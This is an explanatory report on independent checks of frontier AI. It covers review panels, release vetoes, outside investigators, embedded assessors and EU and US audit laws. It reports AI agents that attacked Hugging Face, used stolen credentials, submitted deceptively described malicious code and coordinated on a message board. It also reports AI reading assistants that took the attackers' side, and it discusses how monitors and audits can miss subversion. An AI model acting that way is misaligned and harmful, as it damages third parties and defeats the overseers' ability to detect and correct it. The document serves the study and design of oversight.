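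Separate tests require more staff and time, and two extra weeks would take up about an eighth of a 110-day release cycle. Suppose the delay and the staff cost $10 million per release, and that one model in a thousand would cause $200 billion of damage if nobody stopped it. A second panel that reuses the first panel's tests would prevent about $9 million of expected damage per release, slightly less than it costs. A second panel with fully independent tests would prevent about $22 million. Nobody knows whether the true figure is one in a thousand, and the expected damage prevented changes in proportion to it. The company's own calculation will also tend to favor skipping the second review, because the company pays the whole cost of the delay while most of the damage would fall on other people.

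Experts are harder to find than money. If Heron's company staffs the second review by moving half of the first team, both reviews will be understaffed and done by people who trained together. Recruiting people with different skills for the second review would be better. Gomez and colleagues observe that ordinary security and IT auditors can do much of the work of examining the systems around a model. Such a reviewer could check whether Heron's monitors cover the new release, which specialists in dangerous abilities may never think to do.

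A second review can also blur responsibility. Each panel may look less carefully because it expects the other to catch mistakes, and afterwards each can point to the other's approval. The company can limit this by having each panel record its verdict, with the names of the people responsible, before it sees the other's. It can also save the second review for models near a threshold, and a small update to a model that has already passed does not need one.

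### One person accountable, another able to refuse

OpenAI's framework gives one person the final decision, for good reasons. Somebody has to weigh the risk of a release against its benefits, and a safety committee sees mainly the risk. A committee can also stall, because if every member can block a release and none has to answer for the delay, the safest course for each is to ask for another study. A single decision-maker can act within hours in an emergency, and if the release goes badly, it is clear who made the decision.

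These are reasons to make one person answerable for every release, but not to make that person the only one who can prevent it. Heron's company could let only the chief executive approve a release and also let a safety officer refuse one. The chief executive would still be answerable for every model released, and the officer for every refusal. The chief executive could not blame the officer for a release, because the officer's agreement would be necessary but never sufficient.

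The officer's power to refuse a release would need some limits, since people will blame the officer far more for allowing a disaster than for delaying a useful product. A refusal could come with written reasons and lapse after 30 days unless the board's safety committee upheld it. The chief executive could then appeal to the committee but not overrule the officer. The committee would be the last barrier in a contested case, so its members would need their own access to the test results and to the staff who ran the tests.

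The officer would also need protection. If the chief executive can replace the officer or cut the testing budget, the veto will last only until blocking a release is expensive. OpenAI's advisory group would have this problem even if it gained a veto, because the executives it advises choose its members every year. Moving those appointments to the board would cost almost nothing and wouldn't delay any releases.

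## Outside investigators and embedded assessors

A safety officer or board committee that can refuse a release still depends on the company's staff for evidence. Outsiders could gather their own evidence, and in 2026 OpenAI let several groups of them see more than outsiders usually do, but it set most of the conditions. Those conditions largely determine whether an outside assessment is a separate check or only a review of the company's own account.

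### Six days at OpenAI

On July 29, 2026, OpenAI agreed to let three researchers investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Two worked for METR, and the third, from Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. They had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

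The agreement listed seven questions, six of them similar to ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The list covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide it. It left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

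OpenAI also set the dates, June 26 to July 13, and almost all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. The period included June 27, when on-call staff advised letting the run continue. But none of the seven questions covered how OpenAI's staff had responded, and the agreement allowed no others, so the investigation left out the decisions that most needed an outside opinion.

The investigators could not question the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also had to request data from OpenAI rather than take it directly from the company's systems. OpenAI often agreed to these requests, and nine of its researchers spoke with the investigators in some depth.

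For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a search tends to miss agents that used the message board but did not join the attack. When the investigators pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any use of the board, including some they already had.

They then tested the larger collection by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, but the two came from different systems, so comparing them would probably have revealed a gap in either one. Anyone assessing Heron could ask for two such sources and run the same test in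 a day or two.

### A research assistant from among the attackers

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. If they averaged two million, one person would need about 65 years of full-time work to read all 1,300 at an ordinary speed. The investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used for the other 5% or so of the attacking agents, do most of the reading.

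These assistants made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. One missed a large amount of the data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description to a private Hugging Face project. The assistant that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second assistant, asked to review the case, said the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

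The second assistant was a redundant check, and it made the error worse. The investigators caught no assistant lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) argues that the study was incomplete. It cites this reliance on AI and a complaint by the Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the assistants' work was often wrong or overconfident. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the investigators had conceded much the same themselves. They argue that nobody could have examined so much material in six days without AI.

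That is a good defence of the investigators, but it justifies the schedule less well. With a few more weeks, they could have checked far more by hand. They could also have had another developer's model reread a random sample of transcripts, then checked by hand those on which the two models disagreed. The models would still share some errors, but the second would be less likely to favour copies of the first.

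### Editing with the next invitation in mind

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. The investigators could describe the terms of their work and state at the top whether they thought OpenAI had removed anything important. They wrote that it had not, except where noted in the text. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

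They also admit in a footnote that they knew the report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

The admission is to their credit, but readers can't tell which passages it applies to. A count of agents is much harder to soften than the choice of examples or the content of the summary, which is all that many readers see. An investigator could file the first complete draft with a board committee or a regulator, who could later compare it with the published version. The possibility of that comparison would also make unnecessary softening less tempting.

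The terms were still better than those of two other METR projects at OpenAI that summer. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the published post. Between July 21 and August 11, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring from inside the company. CNA reports that OpenAI staff accompanied them, and that the OpenAI devices they used never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

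It is hard to say exactly what the Hugging Face investigation added to OpenAI's own account, because OpenAI based that account partly on the investigators' findings. Tomek Korbak, then OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigators, later credited them with revealing the scale of the incident. The investigators' count of transcripts with false entries lets outsiders compare it with OpenAI's statement about its logs. But the investigators were not assigned to check OpenAI's report, so the public has two overlapping accounts, neither of which has been audited.

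### From a promise to four agreements

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in independent assessors with the same access as employees. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) dates Sam Altman's matching promise of "employee-like access" at OpenAI to September 12.

On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four organisations. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted by ITPro and in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

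| Assessor | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Findings, with redactions |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A report on released models only, with redactions |
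| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will send six people to OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their controls, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or would endanger security or intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unflattering.

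Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. This protects OpenAI from having rumors published, but it also gives the company a say over the evidence it otherwise controls least. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can refuse requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can also take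 disputes to it.

That last arrangement addresses a weakness in OpenAI's release process, where the committee learns about models mostly from the executives it oversees. It would be even more useful if the committee received findings before it had to consider a release, but a six-week project can't guarantee that.

### How far this falls short of an employee's access

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who says none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

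An assessor would learn from internal messages that the June responders had known about the message board but the July responders did not. Official documents rarely record that kind of failure, because the people who write them don't know what their colleagues knew. thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR's project is also narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote.

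OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. These are reasonable points about a pilot that no law required, but they don't explain why Altman promised more in September. Korbak, by then a former employee, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly.

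In early December, the dispute spread to Apollo Research, one of the assessors. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of limiting the whole assessment to part of one model's training. That part is the largest reinforcement learning run OpenAI has done. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said Meinke had misrepresented the access, which was only initial. He said talks were continuing and Apollo could ask for more. Neither man publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused.

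The scope matters because Apollo is testing whether models have attempted subversion. One clear case, found anywhere, would show that they have, but a clean result from one run would be weak evidence about the others. Narrow access can therefore reveal a problem but not rule one out, so a company hoping for reassurance should want the assessors to see more. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Nightingale's warning that Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive finding. Heron's company should decide in advance that "no conclusion" counts as a failed check, or it will have an incentive to supply too little evidence.

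Anthropic made the original pledge, and in 2026 it let METR test its agent monitoring and estimate how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. These projects show that Anthropic will admit outsiders, but not whether assessors embedded there under the pledge can read internal messages, approach any employee or publish over the company's objection.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on employees who will talk to them. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

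Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that talking to METR was his job. He suspected that he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, a letter from the three said that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

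OpenAI gave a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what their letter described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it was finalising its contracts with outside assessors. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that the alleged offence was sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

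The public evidence isn't enough to determine who is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the dismissals that it could not publish without exposing private employment matters or the information at issue. A company that admits assessors also has to be able to discipline employees who leak. But even justified dismissals can deter other employees, because nobody outside the investigation knows what the three did wrong. An employee who wants to stay within the rules might reasonably avoid the assessors altogether.

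Suppose ten employees know about a problem with Heron, and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an assessor. If they decide independently, the assessor has an 89% chance of hearing about it. If fear reduces each person's chance to 5%, that falls to 40%. If the company also lets the assessor speak to only three of the ten, it falls to 14%. Together, these seemingly modest restrictions leave the assessor much more reliant on documents the company has chosen.

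Heron's company could reduce the fear by putting in writing what employees may tell an assessor and whom to ask when they are unsure. Before dismissing someone who had recently worked with assessors, it could have a board committee review the evidence. That would delay some justified dismissals, so the company should be able to suspend the person's access to its systems during the review.

### Who chooses the assessor, and who pays

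METR normally refuses payment for this kind of assessment but accepts free use of the company's models, and Transluce has similar terms. These terms remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but the assessors still depend on the company. An assessor that wanted to cover its own costs would need about $400,000 for a single investigation like the Hugging Face one. A company can withdraw free computing as easily as a fee, and the footnote about judgement calls shows that even investigators who took no fee worried about future invitations.

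Goodfire is closer to a supplier. thezvi thinks its project resembles contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. A specialist who helps debug a model can be very useful, but if Goodfire's advice shapes a training run, someone else should judge whether the run was safe.

Several other arrangements are possible:

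| Who appoints the assessor | Who pays | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The company | The company | End the contract, or hire someone more lenient |
| The company | The assessor's donors, with free computing from the company | Decline to invite the assessor again |
| A body set up by several companies | A fund to which they all contribute | Press the body jointly for lenient assessors |
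| A public authority | The company, at a fixed rate | Dispute the scope, or supply poor data |

The third arrangement does not have to be expensive. If five companies each contributed $1 million a year, the fund would pay for the computing for about twelve investigations as large as the one at OpenAI. The fourth gives the most protection from pressure, but it usually requires a law, and the authority needs enough expertise to choose well. None of these arrangements automatically gives the assessor the evidence it needs.

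*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal that recommended cooling-off periods for auditors, tries to make such differences visible. It defines an audit as outsiders verifying a developer's safety and security claims through deep, secure access to non-public information. It grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, which range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

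On that description, OpenAI's pilots are closer to the lower end, because they last weeks or months and the company decides much of what the assessors see. They shouldn't be dismissed for this, since most companies could not move straight to continuous verification. A published level would stop a company from presenting a short review as if it offered the same assurance as a permanent one. However, the level describes only how demanding an audit is, so an audit with a high level could still cover the wrong systems.

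### What the company gets in return for access

Companies have real secrets to protect. CNA notes that they worry assessors could take proprietary information to rivals. A stolen model or attack method could be dangerous as well as costly. But some of OpenAI's conditions protect secrets better than others.

Keeping devices on site prevents an assessor from leaving with files and has little effect on the conclusions. Choosing which employees an assessor may talk to can affect the conclusions more. If the assessor has signed a confidentiality agreement and already reads training data, talking to one more engineer adds little risk of a leak but may reveal a problem that the approved employees don't know about. A company can use redaction either to protect confidential information or to influence the conclusions. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions makes misuse easier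 to notice.

Working on the company's machines may also expose an assessor's work to the company. *Position* (2025), a paper on outside evaluations, argues that evaluators, like developers, need privacy. If Heron's developers could see an assessor's test questions, they could train Heron to pass them without making it safer in general. They could also see which employees or incidents the assessor was investigating. The paper considers cryptography and special hardware as ways to keep each side's material from the other. Until those are practical, the company could let a separate group run the assessor's machines and forbid that group to share the machines' records with the training team.

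The simplest test would be to ask the company which secret each restriction protects. If it can't name one, it is probably giving up independence for convenience.

### Four assessors, one source of evidence

OpenAI gave each of the four organisations a different task, so there is little redundancy among them. If Transluce overlooks a flaw in OpenAI's alignment tests, none of the other three has the job of finding it. The clearest overlap is between METR and Apollo, which both look for misaligned behaviour and appear to be concentrating on the same large training run, giving OpenAI some redundancy on that run.

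The assessors may also have much in common. METR and Redwood have investigated OpenAI together twice, and the Redwood researcher worked on the second investigation under a METR contract. Apollo has worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to prevent scheming, so it may be assessing models that its advice helped to shape. In a small field, assessors are also likely to share former colleagues, research papers and ideas about which dangers matter. If they shared a large donor, a change in that donor's priorities could weaken all of them in the same year.

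None of this suggests bad faith. Experience of OpenAI's systems makes these people better at the work, but also more likely to overlook the same things. The protocols in OpenAI's announcement for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods deal with individuals who might favour the company. They would not help with two honest assessors who learned the same methods from the same people. To catch what both might miss, Heron's company would do better to add someone from another field, such as a specialist in computer forensics or industrial accidents.

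The company's control of the evidence is a stronger common cause than any of these. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the data Heron's company supplies leave out the signs of a serious problem. If the signs are there, each assessor has a 20% chance of missing them. One assessor then misses the problem

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 28%

of the time. Four assessors working independently from the same data all miss it

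0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20⁴ = 10.1%

of the time, and no number of further assessors could bring that below 10%. Two assessors whose data came by separate routes, with separate gaps, would both miss it 0.28², or 7.8%, of the time.

So two assessors with separate data would do better than four who shared it. One could work from transcripts the company selects, while the other draws its own sample from the recorders outside Heron's working environment. The figures hold only if the gaps in the two sets of data are unrelated, which would not be the case if one manager approved both sets.

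Sometimes a company shares only its conclusions. When OpenAI tested how dangerous its freely downloadable gpt-oss models could become after hostile retraining, it asked outsiders to review its methods and results, because repeating the work would have taken too many resources. The reviewers suggested improvements, and OpenAI recorded which ones it adopted. A review like this takes little effort and can catch poor reasoning. It can't catch a result that the company left out, and Heron's company should not count it as a second test.

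## What laws require: second verifiers, backups and outside audits

OpenAI could set most of the terms for its outside assessors because no law required it to use them. Laws in the European Union and three American states now address some of the same issues, but they more often require a company to describe its checks than to duplicate them. The main exception is a European rule that two people must confirm certain biometric matches. Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028, but companies will need only one auditor.

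### Two people for one match

The EU AI Act places its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and border control. Remote biometric identification systems are one kind. The Act's Recital 17, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, defines them as systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing biometric data such as faces with a reference database. Unlocking a phone with a face doesn't count. According to the European Commission, neither does a camera that controls entry to a stadium, because visitors have to step in front of it.

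Article 14(5), as reproduced by the compliance-software company Blue Note Logic, forbids an organisation from acting on a match from such a system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those settings could lead to an arrest or a refused entry, so some of the people with the most to lose may not get the second check.

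As with two vetoes at a release gate, requiring both reviewers to agree stops more false matches but also loses more correct ones. If each reviewer independently rejects 5% of correct matches, the pair rejects almost 10%. That loss is reasonable where someone could lose their liberty over a wrong match.

The Act requires little independence between the two reviewers. Recital 73 allows both to work for the same organisation, and one can be the person operating the system. They may therefore look at the same blurred photograph and answer to the same manager. An organisation could easily make the reviews more independent by hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second.

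### Backups and logs in the AI Act

Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but the article doesn't require them to use it. This kind of redundancy is meant to keep the system working, not to check what it does. A hospital could run a triage program on two servers and still have no second check on its advice, because both servers would repeat the same mistake.

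Three more articles cover logs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the log must include at least the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. An investigator could use the record of who verified each match to check whether one reviewer ever disagrees with the other.

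Article 19 requires developers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and Article 26 puts a similar duty on organisations that use the systems. If both parties have the logs, this can produce two separately held copies, but there may be only one if the system runs entirely on the developer's servers. Neither article requires storage at a second site or a recorder that the system can't access.

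Article 31 requires the outside bodies that certify some high-risk systems to be independent of the developer and its competitors. But developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, assess their own compliance. A company can therefore install a backup under Article 15(4) that no independent person has examined.

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that the National Law Review identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the delay covers most of the Act's high-risk duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, including biometric ones, and August 2, 2028 for systems built into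 regulated products.

### Europe's code for the most advanced models

Under the AI Act, a coding agent like Heron isn't high-risk merely because it is powerful. The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, with extra ones for those that could pose "systemic" risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Developers can use the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply.

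The code asks developers to allocate four responsibilities for these risks:

- A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages them.
- Executives who run activities such as research or product development own the risks that those activities create.
- Another executive, who does not run those activities, supports and monitors the work of managing the risks.
- Someone such as the head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the arrangements are adequate.

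A company that follows this pattern, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to comply, but it can use a different one. The pattern resembles the three-lines model. Its most useful feature is the third responsibility, because it separates the executive who monitors the risks from those who create them.

Under the code, developers should also have qualified, independent outside evaluators test a model, as well as testing it themselves. This is closer to real redundancy than anything in the high-risk rules. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already assessed and at least as safe with regard to the risk in question, or if the developer searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds no one qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

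The second exception is practical, since few people can do this work. But the developer judges how much uncertainty to add, so another internal opinion replaces the missing outside one. Developers could reduce the problem by booking evaluators before training ends.

### What three American states require

California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act place their main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

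The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier AI developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. The developer must also report how far outsiders were involved in assessing each new model, but the law apparently doesn't require it to involve any.

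Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes New York's framework requirements as identical to California's. New York adds an oversight office in its financial regulator, which large developers pay for in proportion to their share. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* recounts that legislators removed the bill's original requirement for outside auditors. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

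Of the three laws, only Illinois's requires an audit, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the most significant difference between them. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of SB 315, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither party can have a financial interest in the other, though the developer can pay the auditor a fee that doesn't depend on the result.

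The auditor has a legal right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, whereas OpenAI's assessors have had to negotiate for access. The developer can still restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to work on its premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit.

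Illinois protects safety employees who report dangers to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not include outside auditors among those recipients. The dismissals at OpenAI showed why such protection matters. An employee who tells an auditor about a broken monitor might have to rely on other whistleblower law, which could weaken these audits.

SB 813, one of two newer California laws about the people who check AI systems, requires a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). These organizations must have no operational or management dependence on the company they assess. They can charge market rates, but not fees that depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire one.

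Under AB 1405, in the version given by CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must register first, starting in 2029. Auditors can't evaluate their own work or seek a job with the client during the audit. An auditing firm also can't assign someone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the client within the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would also have stopped auditors from joining the client for a year after the audit, but the final law dropped that rule, so they can seek a job there as soon as the audit ends.

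| State law | Who must check | How it defines independence | Who pays | Must anyone repeat a check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer | No test for outside assessors | The developer | No |
| California SB 813 | Nobody, but developers can hire a designated verifier | No operational or management dependence on the company | The company, but not by result | No |
| California AB 1405 | A registered auditor, if an audit takes place | No interest likely to impair judgement, and no auditing one's own work | The company, at a reasonable rate | No |
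| Illinois SB 315 | One outside auditor each year | No financial interest in either direction | The developer, but not by result | No |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer, with a state office supervising | No test for outside assessors | Developers, who also fund the office | No |

SB 813 tries to reduce duplication by requiring the agency, where practicable, to let companies reuse an audit they commissioned to meet a similar requirement elsewhere. This saves money, but if several states accept the same report, an auditor's mistake in it will mislead all of them.

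The federal government has relied on promises made in an accord that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. California and New York do not ask for an outside auditor, but NDTV Profit notes that nobody can enforce the accord in court.

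### One monitoring team and one auditor

Suppose Heron's company is large enough to be covered by all these laws and offers Heron in the EU and the three states. It has one internal team that monitors Heron and reports to the head of research, and one auditor who visits each year for a fixed fee.

The company has more outside checking than California and New York require, but it still has to publish an accurate framework and the required reports. It also meets the Illinois audit rule if the auditor is competent and neither has a financial interest in the other. If the same auditor checks compliance with Californian law after 2028, it will have to register, and it can't have helped build the monitor it examines. SB 813 doesn't require anything of the company.

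The European code is harder to satisfy. An audit confirming that the company followed its procedures doesn't test Heron, so the company would still need outside evaluators unless an exception applied. If the head of research is also the executive who monitors risk, the company departs from the code's recommended pattern and would have to justify its arrangement.

Even if the company followed all these rules, several single points of failure could remain. The monitoring team could depend on one log and one set of credentials. One executive alone could decide whether to stop Heron. The auditor would see mainly the evidence the company supplied, and nobody would check the auditor's work.

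An annual visit is also slow. If a gap in the monitoring opens on a random day, the next audit is six months away on average. If each audit has an independent 80% chance of finding the gap, the average delay is

0.5 + 0.2/0.8 × 1 = 0.75 years

or nine months. A second auditor, equally good and visiting halfway between the first one's visits, would cut this to four and a half months. Planting a test case every week could reveal the same gap within days and would cost much less, but none of these laws specifically requires it.

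### Box-ticking and the burden on smaller firms

One objection to mandatory audits is that they become a formality. In Illinois, the auditor largely checks whether a company has followed a framework that the company wrote. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored poorly, so a company could comply fully with a framework that commits it to very little. Stricter commitments would be harder to meet, which gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

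The Illinois law partly addresses this. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls. Under the statute, this includes whether senior staff have the power to carry out their duties. An auditor could report, for example, that the safety officer had never seen the full test results. California's AB 1405 requires auditors to disclose gaps in the evidence they received, which makes a superficial audit easier to recognise. Audits under these provisions can show whether a company's checks exist and operate, but not whether Heron is safe.

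Legal protection can also encourage superficial audits. An early draft of SB 813, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant in court but doesn't settle the case.

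Supporters compare AI audits to financial audits. A California Legislature analysis quotes the office of AB 1405's author as arguing that independent audits can identify risks and build trust, as they do in capital markets. But financial auditors can also have conflicts of interest. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting and other services than for auditing, and Andersen approved accounts that proved badly misleading. AB 1405 addresses part of that problem by banning auditors from auditing their own work, but clients can still choose and dismiss their auditors.

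The other main objection is cost, especially for smaller firms. The California Legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The thresholds in the frontier laws answer this objection well. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $2 million audit would cost 0.4% of revenue. Companies that only build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

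Small auditors have more reason to worry about fees. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimates that an earlier version of the registration scheme would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If 50 auditors split the lower figure equally, each would pay $100,000 a year. Fees that high could drive out specialist non-profits, leaving fewer auditors to choose from and more companies relying on the same one. The state could avoid this by basing fees on each auditor's income.

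The revenue threshold leaves out a start-up that has raised billions from investors but earned little, even though its model could be as dangerous as a large company's. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might eventually pose catastrophic risks, and that more legislation might then be needed.
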